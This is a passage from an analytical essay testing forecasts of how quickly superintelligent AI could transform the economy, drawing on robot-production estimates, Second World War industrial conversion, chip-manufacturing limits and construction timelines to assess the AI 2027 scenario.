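Some people who expect fast change object to comparing AI with electricity. They argue that somebody has to redesign a factory to make use of electric motors, whereas an educated immigrant looks for work, learns the local customs and starts a business if nobody is hiring. AI that could do the same might enter the economy in months. Immigration is a mixed precedent, though. Arrivals from the former Soviet Union raised Israel's population by about 12% in the early 1990s, and many of them were highly educated. The economy absorbed them, but numerous engineers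 and doctors spent their first years in unskilled jobs while they learned Hebrew and qualified for local licences. An ASI would already know the language, but it would still need the licences, and it couldn't legally own a company or sign a contract in its own name.

Binder treats slow diffusion as a delay of a few years, which would be right if companies hesitated once and then expanded at full speed. A delay in every round of growth would slow the economy more. In his one-industry model, a ten-year delay per round raises the doubling time from 11 months to 4.4 years, so output still grows about 17% a year. But the model assumes full reinvestment and that machines do all the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would give machines so much freedom.

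### AI ability and productivity in 2026

AI abilities have recently grown much faster than the economy. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours. That same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large".

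The gap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe between ability and reliability explains some of this. Suppose that AI is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task. A model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would then be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than about 23 minutes. Many employers need at least that much reliability, especially when checking the work is expensive. But if METR's trend continued, models would be 99% reliable on eight-hour tasks in about 16 months. Unreliability on its own is therefore a weak reason to expect a delay of decades.

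The AI Futures Project can cite the AI companies as evidence of fast change. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Change has been slower in most other work. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In May 2026 the journalist Thompson noted that radiology jobs were still increasing, unemployment was below 5%, and economic growth was about average.

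A rule can slow the use of AI at first and let it speed up later. In October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Because these stages depend on the number of patients, the company would reach the lightest supervision in 25 days if it had 20 new patients a day. Extending the permission to more diseases and states could take much longer, because officials must agree to each extension.

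All this is good evidence about today's AI but only weak evidence about ASI. Companies use current systems cautiously partly because people have to direct them and correct their mistakes, and an ASI would need far less of that help. Law, habit and old equipment would still cause delays. Productivity figures combine the effects of all these causes, so they can't show how much of the lag would remain. An ASI might also bypass slow companies because, unlike an electric motor, it could design a factory, raise the money and recruit the staff for any owner who asked.

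The productivity figures are also a poor test because it is still early. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research inside one company well before it transforms industry, so weak productivity growth at this stage is compatible with either view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

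### Who could refuse, and for how long

Many people and institutions could delay the change. Legislatures can ban a use of AI, licensing boards can reserve work for people, courts can make companies pay for accidents, and towns can refuse land for factories. Insurers can refuse coverage, and customers can refuse to buy. Change can also be delayed when nobody opposes it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

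Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that resistance to adopting AI might fail because new companies, countries with few rules, or firms that ignore the law, as Uber did with taxi regulations, could adopt it first and outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a lead of a few months in building the best AI would decide a contest between great powers, since rivals soon catch up. They think the country that puts AI to better use will gain more. This gives governments a strong reason to remove the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last. They reply that no country can do so overnight, whatever its policy.

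The pressure on a government to adopt advanced AI would depend on how fast its rivals grow. Suppose a country refuses advanced AI for ten years and grows 2% a year. If a rival that started at the same size grows 5% a year, it ends up about a third larger, which voters might accept. If the rival doubles its output every year, it ends up more than 800 times larger. Refusal is therefore easier to sustain when growth is slow, and it helps keep growth slow. Very fast growth anywhere would make refusal dangerous for any country with enemies.

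Countries that refused a technology in the past mostly did so when the consequences were tolerable. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, soon after losing most of its Russian gas, while China was building more than twenty reactors. Competition did not change Germany's decision, but the decision led to higher electricity prices, not defeat in a war. Military uses of AI would put governments under more pressure, and Narayanan and Kapoor left those uses out of their 2025 analysis of rivalry between the United States and China. They also accept that an attacker can do harm with AI without the slow organisational changes that a hospital or a bank must make to use it.

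A refusal would also have to cover the places where factories could multiply. If most countries kept human doctors, judges and teachers, daily life there would change slowly, but factories in the United States or China could keep multiplying. Stopping that growth would probably require both governments to agree on limits and trust each other to keep them. Either government could also keep strict rules in its cities and suspend them in a desert zone full of robots, as both do in *AI 2027*. Most residents might then notice little for several years, even as the country's industrial output grew many times over.

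## How fast factories, robots and chips have been scaled up

The first robots in a zone have to be made in ordinary factories. Unless nanotechnology arrives very early, every forecast of fast physical change depends on this stage, so records of past industrial expansion are relevant to all of them.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary people run and staff the factories, and mostly leave out robots building robots. Their figures are therefore a baseline for judging how much a superintelligence would have to add.

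### Five kinds of robot

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoid robots is the most dramatic and the least reliable. If it continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. But the trend starts from very few machines, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because they can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the figure for four-legged robots more, since companies buy these for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut the price of four-legged robots to less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

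Factories have used robotic arms for decades and were already buying close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. Growth in an old market can pick up again, as it did in the 2010s when China expanded its manufacturing. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in production before and after several shocks to see how much a sudden need speeds it up. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column gives the doubling time that corresponds to the multiplier after the shock.

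| Product | Before the shock | After the shock | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

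In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply the same range to robots. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a shock like the one that hit fighter planes would raise that to about fivefold, a doubling every five months. They expect output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots to double every 10 to 16 months.

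This method probably overstates how fast humanoid production would grow, because it multiplies a growth rate measured from a tiny base. Suppose the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when Denain and Rivière project production of 200,000 humanoids a year. Their method then gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The upper figure requires output to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, faster than anything in the table. If output grew as fast as American fighter plane production did, it would reach about 4 million a year, and if it grew as fast as synthetic rubber production, about 20 million.

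Cheap robots that can replace workers might attract much more money than any of these products did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The drone multiplier of 1.32 may also be too low. During the war in Ukraine, makers of small drones that a pilot steers through a camera went from building them in workshops to producing more than two million a year, so the multiplier probably covers many other kinds of drones.

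### The American conversion of 1940 to 1944

The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose 16-fold in four years, but growth slowed every year, from a more than threefold increase in 1941 to an increase of about 12% in 1944. Smaller industries sometimes grew faster. Tank production rose about twelvefold in 1941, from roughly 330 to 4,000, and synthetic rubber production rose about tenfold in 1943, after companies had spent two years mainly building the plants.

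Much of this was under way before the country entered the war. Britain and France had been ordering American aircraft since 1938, and their money helped pay for new engine and aircraft plants. President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, 19 months before Pearl Harbor. Roughly one worker in seven was unemployed that year, so factories could expand without taking many people from other work. Car companies kept making cars, selling nearly four million in 1941, until the government ordered them to stop in February 1942.

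Car companies also did much of their war work in new buildings. Chrysler began building a tank plant outside Detroit in September 1940, finished its first tanks the following April and started mass production that summer. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941 and completed its first bomber there in September 1942, but did not reach its target of about one an hour until the spring of 1944.

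In January 1942 General Motors began converting five existing car plants on the East Coast to build naval aircraft. The first fighter flew at the end of August, about eight months later, and the plants delivered only a few dozen aircraft by the end of the year. They made more than 13,000 in all during the war.

*AI 2027* guesses, while stating that it is very uncertain, that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War. At that speed, Willow Run would have gone from bare ground to producing a bomber an hour in seven months instead of three years, and General Motors would have flown its first fighter in about seven weeks.

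A superintelligence could almost eliminate some of the wartime delays. It would not need two years to persuade car companies to stop making cars if it already had the government's support. At Willow Run, the air force kept changing the bomber's design, which forced Ford to alter its tools. New workers often left because they had nowhere nearby to live. Better planning would have prevented much of this, and an AI that coached workers through each task could have shortened their training.

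Other delays were physical. Factories everywhere needed machine tools at once, and machine-tool makers needed more of them to expand. By Amdahl's law, a project can be sped up fivefold only if the steps that can't be shortened took no more than a fifth of the original time. For Willow Run, that fifth is about seven months, which would have to cover construction and every other delay that better management can't remove. Even the fastest modern builders would need nearly all of that time for construction.

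### How long a factory takes today

Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Chinese robot factory would take six to nine months if money were no constraint, though most Chinese factories take 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Refitting an old one is quicker. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. General Motors took about as long to get its first fighter into the air in 1942, so conversions are not obviously faster now, despite eighty years of better technology.

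To estimate how many factories robots would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a small plant of 70,000 square feet where the American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the figure for car factories. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take 110 million square feet, or twenty very large plants. About 40,000 people could build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

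The staffing figure is optimistic. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that density the twenty plants would need nearly 800,000 workers. So far the plant makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, a small fraction of its target. But even 800,000 workers would be less than 1% of China's industrial workforce, so a shortage of workers is unlikely to limit the first ten million robots.

### The part that runs out first

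Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of robot parts with what each robot needs, and found that precision reducers would run out first. A reducer is a set of gears that turns the fast, weak spin of an electric motor into the slow, strong movement that a joint such as a robot's knee needs.

| Type of reducer | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|
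| Planetary (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

These ceilings assume that nobody else buys reducers, but makers of robotic arms need them too. Better hands would lower the ceilings further. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, demand for reducers could triple or more. Robots for warehouses and simple factory work can probably manage with much cruder hands, especially if clever software compensates.

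Reducers are far easier to make than computer chips. They must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and they can be made without a clean room. Manufacturers' current plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a sudden surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

They combine the limits on factories and parts to estimate what the world could produce by the end of 2030 if the shock came at the end of 2027. For humanoids, 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. They expect 8 to 15 million four-legged robots. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million fairly easily, because makers can expand without special factories.

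### Testing a million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, ASI arrives in December 2027, and a year later the special economic zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. If all of these were humanoids, output would have to rise 60-fold from the projected 200,000 a year:

12,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 60

ln 60 / ln 2 ≈ 5.9 doublings

12 months ÷ 5.9 ≈ 2 months per doubling

A 60-fold rise would take four years at the wartime growth rate of American fighter plane production, and two years and eight months at that of synthetic rubber. Growth five times faster would cut these times to about ten months and six months. The scenario's figure of a million robots a month is therefore consistent with its assumption about conversion, but it depends almost entirely on that factor of five.

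The zones also open only in mid-2028. If humanoid output had kept doubling every nine months until then, it would have to double every five weeks for the rest of the year to match the scenario. Real output would rise less smoothly. At the density of car factories, 12 million humanoids a year would need about 24 very large plants, and if companies started them all at once, production would stay almost flat for months and then jump. Even at the best Chinese speed, new plants begun in July 2028 would open too late, between January and April 2029. The scenario therefore has to rely on converting existing factories, which is its stated plan, and on finishing in weeks a job that now takes six to ten months.

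The need for parts makes the schedule even harder to meet. Twelve million humanoids a year would use 24 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Output of seven other components, including motors, torque sensors and several kinds of precision screw, would have to grow about three- to tenfold. The parts makers would be expanding at the same time as the robot factories, and a delay at any one of them could hold up the finished robots. An ASI could design a robot that used fewer scarce parts, but somebody would still have to test it and make the tools to build it.

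The scenario is fast but not absurd compared with Denain and Rivière's estimates. They think people could plausibly be making up to ten million humanoids a year three years after a shock. The scenario reaches slightly more than that in one year, so an ASI would have to carry out the whole expansion a little over three times as fast as people could in a good case. If building or refitting the factories took six to nine months, three to six months would remain for design, contracts, parts and the increase to full production.

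The scenario describes "a variety of robots", so they don't have to be humanoid. If every robot counted, the world would already have passed the test, because it made about four million robot vacuum cleaners, drones and other small machines a month in 2025. A fairer test would count machines that can do factory and construction work. Adding the projected output of arms and four-legged robots to that of humanoids gives about 1.4 million a year at the end of 2027. Output would then need to rise about ninefold, or double every four months. That is still faster than any of the shocks in the table, but much closer to them. However, the target is easier partly because it counts less useful machines, such as arms bolted to the floor, which can't replace a builder.

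The test also becomes easier if ASI arrives later. Suppose humanoid production doubled every nine months after 2027. It would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, and getting to 12 million within the next year would take less than two more doublings. The speed of physical change after ASI therefore depends partly on how many robots companies can already make when it arrives.

### From car plants to a billion robots

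Todd suggests in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could raise production to a billion humanoid robots a year within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer. He bases the billion figure on weight. The world makes roughly 90 million cars and other light vehicles a year, and each weighs about as much as fifteen humanoids, so the same factories might produce about a billion humanoids a year.

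Weight is a poor basis for comparing robot production with car production, since a robot has many more motors and joints than a car. A billion humanoids with 22 precision reducers each would need about 1,300 times as many reducers as the world makes now. In the online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd accepted that making robots might take twice as much work per kilogram as making cars, and mentioned an estimate that the robots' batteries would need ten times today's lithium production. Another participant objected that robots would need frequent repairs. A car that ran twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, about 22 times the American average, and would probably wear out several engines and gearboxes.

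In the same discussion, Kokotajlo used the war as his guide, recalling that production of combat aircraft rose tenfold within a year or two and then doubled yearly. Production of all military aircraft fits the slow end of this, as it rose eightfold in two years and less than doubled in the third. He guessed that people could increase production of humanoid robots tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd pointed out that wartime industry had never kept up such a pace for so long. Kokotajlo guessed that with an ASI in charge, production would reach a billion a year within about a year of the ASI's arrival. That is about eighty times what his own published scenario shows a year after ASI.

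Lee expects a much slower expansion. In Cotra and Lee, a debate between the two, he estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots. The lower end of that range looks safer than the upper. If production reached ten million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled yearly, the total made after that date would pass 100 million at the end of 2033, six years after the shock. If production started from 1.5 million a year instead, the total would pass 100 million between eight and nine years after the shock. Neither calculation includes a superintelligence or robots that build robots, but both assume that a good prototype is ready when the expansion begins.

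### Why chips are harder

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who deploys AI in a Samsung chip plant in the United States considers what would happen if AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that the growth rate of chip output would be only 20 to 30% higher over the next two or three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived as well. Output of all chips would grow about 9% a year instead of 7%, and output of the most advanced chips 17 to 18% instead of 14%. After three years, output of the most advanced chips would be at most about 11% higher than it would have been otherwise.

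The engineer calls the figure a guess and wrote the post with heavy help from an AI model, but bases the figure partly on experience. A leading-edge plant costs $10 to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Making chips then takes thousands of steps on a silicon disc called a wafer, and completing them all can take months. A change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, and some faults show up only when the plant is processing a thousand wafers a day.

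To raise a chip plant's yield, meaning the share of chips that work, engineers have to run wafers, study the faults, adjust the machines and run more wafers. Reaching a good yield usually takes one to two years, or four to eight rounds if each takes three months. Faster thinking would shorten the gaps between rounds, and an AI could learn more from each round or test more variations side by side, but it would still have to wait for each three-month run to finish. Humanoid robots would add little, since machines already do nearly everything in chip plants except repairs.

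The most advanced chips also depend on one company, ASML in the Netherlands, which is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest patterns. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, and the Samsung engineer estimates that assembling and installing one takes seven to nine months. The post gives ASML's output as both 65 machines a quarter and 65 a year, and the yearly figure is correct. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027. It was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to roughly 110 machines a year.

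These plans show how much the industry can expand and how far it is from doubling every year. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would take growth of about 75% a year. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that deliveries in 2026 would be more than 50% higher than in 2025, with no AGI involved. Customers still want more, and some want to place orders for 2030. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), by October the company expected demand to exceed its planned capacity in those two years and was looking for ways to expand further.

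Advanced chip output depends on all the EUV machines in use, so it responds slowly to new deliveries. Before 2026, chipmakers had bought roughly 300 of these machines. Doubling that number in one year would have taken nearly five times as many machines as ASML could make. If ASML instead doubled its deliveries every year from 2027, the number of machines in use would grow 36% in the first year, 53% in the second, 69% in the third and still only 82% in the fourth. Steel and machinery output could therefore reach Binder's yearly doubling several years before advanced chip output did.

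### Ways around the chip shortage

A shortage of new chips would matter less if AI made better use of existing ones. The price of using AI has recently fallen steeply, mostly because of better software and chip designs rather than more chip plants. The engineer accepts that AI could improve itself very quickly through more efficient algorithms, without extra hardware. The limits on chip plants are therefore a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, though they could still slow an industrial explosion.

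The supply of advanced chips may hardly limit the scenario's first million robots a month, but it could easily stop production from growing another eightyfold. About sixty of the largest AI chips fit on one wafer, and chipmakers can process roughly a million advanced wafers a month. If every robot carried one such chip, a million robots a month would take less than 2% of that capacity. A billion robots a year would take about 17 million wafers, more than all the advanced plants can process in a year.

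An ASI might also find another way to print chips. ASML can make about 130 of its older immersion machines a year, and these can produce quite fine patterns if a plant exposes each wafer several times, though this costs more and usually causes more faults. A completely new method could avoid the wait for EUV machines, and the engineer lists this among the discoveries that would overturn the estimate. It would still need new equipment, and plants using it would have to run their own rounds of test wafers.

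The estimate covers only two or three years and an AI weaker than a superintelligence, so it is only weak evidence against forecasts for a decade. If ASML's output kept growing 30% a year, in ten years it would be making about 900 EUV machines a year, nearly fourteen times as many as now. Its suppliers could build new plants in that time, and chipmakers could complete several rounds of construction and testing. An ASI that arrived tomorrow would start without these extra machines and plants, and for its first year or two it would have to work mostly with chips from existing plants.

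## How fast cities and infrastructure have been built

A transformed world would need robots and chips, but also new homes, railways, power lines and cities, which people mostly build on site. Anyone who expects a rebuilt world within a year or two is therefore also forecasting how fast construction can go. The table lists some of the fastest projects on record, along with typical, slow and failed ones.

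| Project | Time taken | Scale | What "finished" meant | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency hospital, Wuhan | 10 days, 2020 | 1,000 beds | Ready for its first patients | Record |
| Colossus data centre, Memphis | 122 days, 2024 | 100,000 AI chips | Chips running in an old factory | Record |
| Average US house | 234 days | One home | Site work complete | Typical |
| Empire State Building | 13.5 months, 1930–31 | 85 floors | Open but largely empty | Record |
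| Colossus 2, Memphis | 15.5 months, 2025–26 | 946 megawatts | Chips running, more buildings to come | Record |
| Beijing–Shanghai high-speed railway | 38 months, 2008–11 | 1,318 km | Carrying passengers | Record |
| Brasília | 41 months, 1956–60 | About 140,000 residents | Inaugurated with half the plan ready | Record |
| Large dam | 8.6 years on average | One dam | Complete | Typical |
| Xiong'an, China | 9 years so far, from 2017 | 5,300 buildings | Still growing | Fast |
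| Dubai | 10 years, 2000–10 | From 0.9 to 1.9 million residents | No end point | Fast |
| World Trade Center, New York | Over 10 years, from 1961 | Two 110-storey towers | Complete | Slow |
| HS2 railway, England | At least 18 years, from 2012 | One main line | No trains yet | Slow |
| Shenzhen | 20 years, 1980–2000 | From 0.3 to 7 million residents | No end point | Record |
| The Line, Saudi Arabia | From 2021 | Planned for 9 million residents | Halted until after 2030 | Failed |

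These times have different starting points. Tishman and Lehrer (2024), in *Capitalism hasn't forgotten the construction industry*, say the Empire State Building took one year and 45 days, which leaves out more than six months of design and demolition. The investment firm BOND's figure for houses comes from US Census data, which also count only the work on site. The time for HS2 starts at the government's approval, and the time for the World Trade Center starts at the first idea.

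### What counted as finished

Most of the fastest projects needed to do very little to count as finished. Workers in Wuhan built their hospital from prefabricated rooms at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the authorities closed it ten weeks after it opened. In 2013, builders in nearby Huanggang began a permanent hospital campus with the same number of beds. They completed the structures in 2016 and were still fitting them out in January 2020, when the pandemic forced the city to open the hospital four months early.

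Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus computer cluster to train AI models. Musk said the work took 122 days from start to finish (Fortune, 2024), but xAI installed the computers in a closed Electrolux appliance factory, so it didn't have to construct a building. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, other companies took around 15 months to build large clusters.

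In October 1956 the Brazilian government gave itself three years and ten months to build a new capital, Brasília. President Kubitschek opened the city four months early, on 21 April 1960. Domus' *Brasilia celebrates its 60th anniversary* puts the construction time at 41 months. Oliveira (2006), in *Brasília*, argues that it was then only partly a capital and far from being a city. Only half of the urban plan was ready. Builders had given priority to the airport, the president's residence and the main public buildings, and some of the buildings didn't work yet. Much of the government's staff hadn't arrived.

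The site's workforce grew from just over 250 when building started in 1956 to 28,000 by March 1958, according to Google Arts & Culture. It doubled about every two and a half months, faster than almost any wartime industry grew, but the city still took another two years. A shortage of workers therefore doesn't explain why even half a city took so long. A superintelligence with plenty of robots could have a similar problem, because roads, drains and foundations have to be built before most of what depends on them.

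China announced Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, in April 2017. By March 2026 it had 5,300 buildings and 1.41 million residents, according to Xinhua's *China's Xiong'an New Area evolves from blueprint into vibrant city* (2026). More than a million people already lived in the three counties it replaced, so most of the residents were not newcomers. CGTN (2026), another state news organisation, puts total investment at over 1 trillion yuan, or about $145 billion. The project had ample money and political support, and planners put water, power and roads in place before bringing people in.

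Shenzhen's population doubled roughly every four and a half years for two decades after the government made it a special economic zone in 1980. That growth, about 17% a year, is extraordinary for a very large city but far slower than the yearly doubling that some forecasters expect of an automated economy.

### How often large projects run late

Famous records give too hopeful a picture, because people remember the Empire State Building and forget most ordinary projects. Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford University has tried to correct this with a database of more than 16,000 projects, described in The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023). In an article for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about 48% of big projects finish on budget and 8.5% finish on budget and on time. The other 91.5% run over budget, over schedule or both. Only 0.5% meet both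 targets and deliver the benefits their sponsors promised.

*Should we build more large dams?* (2014), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, found that eight in ten large dams finished late. The average dam took 44%, or 2.3 years, longer than planned, and planners' estimates had not improved over time. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian dam, compared delays across project types. Of the project types it compared with dams, only nuclear power stations had significantly longer delays, while roads, tunnels, wind farms and solar plants had significantly shorter ones.

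These percentages compare a project with its own plan, so they measure bad forecasting as well as slow building. A superintelligence could probably plan much better than people. But even if better planning eliminated the average dam's 2.3-year delay, the dam would still take more than six years to build. Saving more time would require doing the work faster or choosing something easier to build.

Hurley, writing for Boston University, reports on a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, which finished almost two years late on average. Solar plants and power lines, however, often finished ahead of schedule or below their expected cost. Builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times, so they can fix a mistake early and use the improved method for the rest of the job. An automated economy could favour projects of this kind and avoid huge one-off structures.

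The Line, by contrast, has fallen far short of its plan. Saudi Arabia intended it to be a city of 9 million people inside two mirrored skyscrapers about 170 km long (Domus, *Is Saudi Arabia’s The Line megaproject coming to a halt?*, 2026). It was part of NEOM, a development that the crown prince launched in 2017. NEOM's executives once expected 1.5 million residents by 2030, then 300,000, and now at most 100,000. *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) cites budget deficits, weak foreign investment and doubts about the projects' feasibility as reasons for the halt. NEOM's football stadium for the 2034 World Cup may also be dropped, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026).

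NEOM had a powerful government behind it and few neighbours who could object, so removing opposition doesn't guarantee speed. A superintelligence might have made the design cheaper or advised the crown prince to build something else, but it could not have made investors want a 170 km long skyscraper.

### One project's time and the world's rate

The figures so far are build times. The building rate, meaning how much is finished per year across all projects, can be very high even when every project is slow. China opened its first 350 km/h railway in 2008 and had about 48,000 km of high-speed line by the end of 2024. The Beijing–Shanghai line took more than three years to build, but the network grew by about 3,000 km a year, equivalent to opening that whole line every five months.

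Xiong'an had 50 million square metres of new floor space by February 2025, after nearly eight years, according to China Daily (2025). The world adds 12.7 million square metres every day, according to GlobalABC's *Global Status Report*, so it adds as much as Xiong'an did about every four days. Hardly any of those buildings went up in four days; the total is so large because crews were working on a vast number of them at once.

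How long would it take to replace everything at that rate? The world had 273 billion square metres of floor space in 2024, according to UNEP's *Global Status Report for Buildings and Construction 2025–2026* (2026). In that year the stock grew by 3.4 billion square metres of homes and 1.3 billion of other buildings:

273 billion ÷ 4.7 billion a year ≈ 58 years

This is a little too pessimistic, because some construction only replaces old buildings that are lost and doesn't add to the stock. UNEP says that about half of the buildings of 2050 don't exist yet. If the stock keeps growing 1.7% a year, that implies that about 1% of today's buildings disappear each year. The world would then be building about 7.4 billion square metres a year, and at that rate replacing everything would take 37 years.

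To do it in one year, the world would need 37 times as much construction work as now. Materials would have to grow less, because buildings use only part of the world's cement and steel. Suppose that each square metre takes 200 kg of cement and 50 kg of steel, which is plausible for ordinary concrete buildings. The world produces roughly 4 billion tonnes of cement and 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. If roads, cars and other uses took as much as they do now, these increases would be necessary:

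| What has to grow | Increase needed to replace all floor space in one year |
|---|---|
| Construction work | 37 times |
| Cement output | 14 times |
| Steel output | 8 times |
| Construction machines in use, working round the clock | 11 times |

The figure for machines assumes that each one works 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. It also leaves out the harder problem of making them. If a crane or digger lasts ten years, manufacturers now make about a tenth of the world's stock each year, so adding ten times the present stock within one year would take about 100 times their current output. None of these figures covers roads, bridges or pipes, or clearing away the old buildings.

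Such increases would be impossible in the first year after superintelligence unless it could do without ordinary industry, but they look more feasible later. If the building rate doubled every year from today's level, new floor space would equal the whole present stock in the sixth year. The yearly-doubling view therefore allows for a mostly rebuilt world within a decade of when the doublings start, if people want one. They may not, because most people would object to losing a sound house, and a richer population might spend its money on other things.

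### One building, step by step

The building rate depends on how many projects start, but a forecast about the first year depends more on how long each one takes. To show where a superintelligence could save time, the table uses a hypothetical twelve-storey block of flats in a Western city that takes 24 months from the decision to build until people move in. It divides that time, in months, using illustrative assumptions. In the third case, a government provides the land and money, waives permits and lets builders reuse a finished design.

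| Step | What could shorten it | Today | ASI plans, people build | ASI plans, robots build | Robots in a special zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | ASI | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permits | Neither, without officials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Finance and land | Neither, without owners and lenders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delivery of materials | Both | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Site work | Mainly robots | 7.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
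| Curing and drying | Neither, without other materials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Testing | Both, in part | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People moving in | Mostly neither | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **17** | **12** | **3** |
| **Speed-up** | | | **1.4 times** | **2 times** | **8 times** |

Fast thinking helps most with design. Even people can avoid much of the delay from design by starting other work before it is finished, as the Empire State Building's builders did. According to *Building fast and slow*, by the construction writer Brian Potter, they began demolishing the old hotel on the site before the architects had finished a preliminary design, and they were still designing the upper floors when the first steel went up. The architects also kept everything simple and repetitive. The outside of the building has 5,704 aluminium panels, for example, in only 18 variations.

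Permits depend on other people, so an ASI could write a perfect application in seconds and then wait months for a hearing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an average of about 4.5 years for reviews under the main US environmental law between 2010 and 2018. If the block of flats needed a review that long instead of its four-month permit, the whole project would take 74 months, and a superintelligence with robots would cut that only to 62. Permission was easier to get for the Empire State Building, whose developers wanted to use stronger steel than the city's rules allowed. They lobbied the mayor, who changed the law just as the steelwork began.

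Securing finance and land can delay construction just as much. An ASI might find a willing lender in minutes, but it can't force an owner to sell. Lawsuits from displaced residents helped delay the World Trade Center, along with strikes, political opposition and difficult ground.

Materials take time to make and ship, so a planner can save time by choosing products that are already available. The Empire State Building's designers chose another kind of marble when a quarry couldn't supply the one they wanted quickly enough, and the project bought an entire German quarry to get the replacement.

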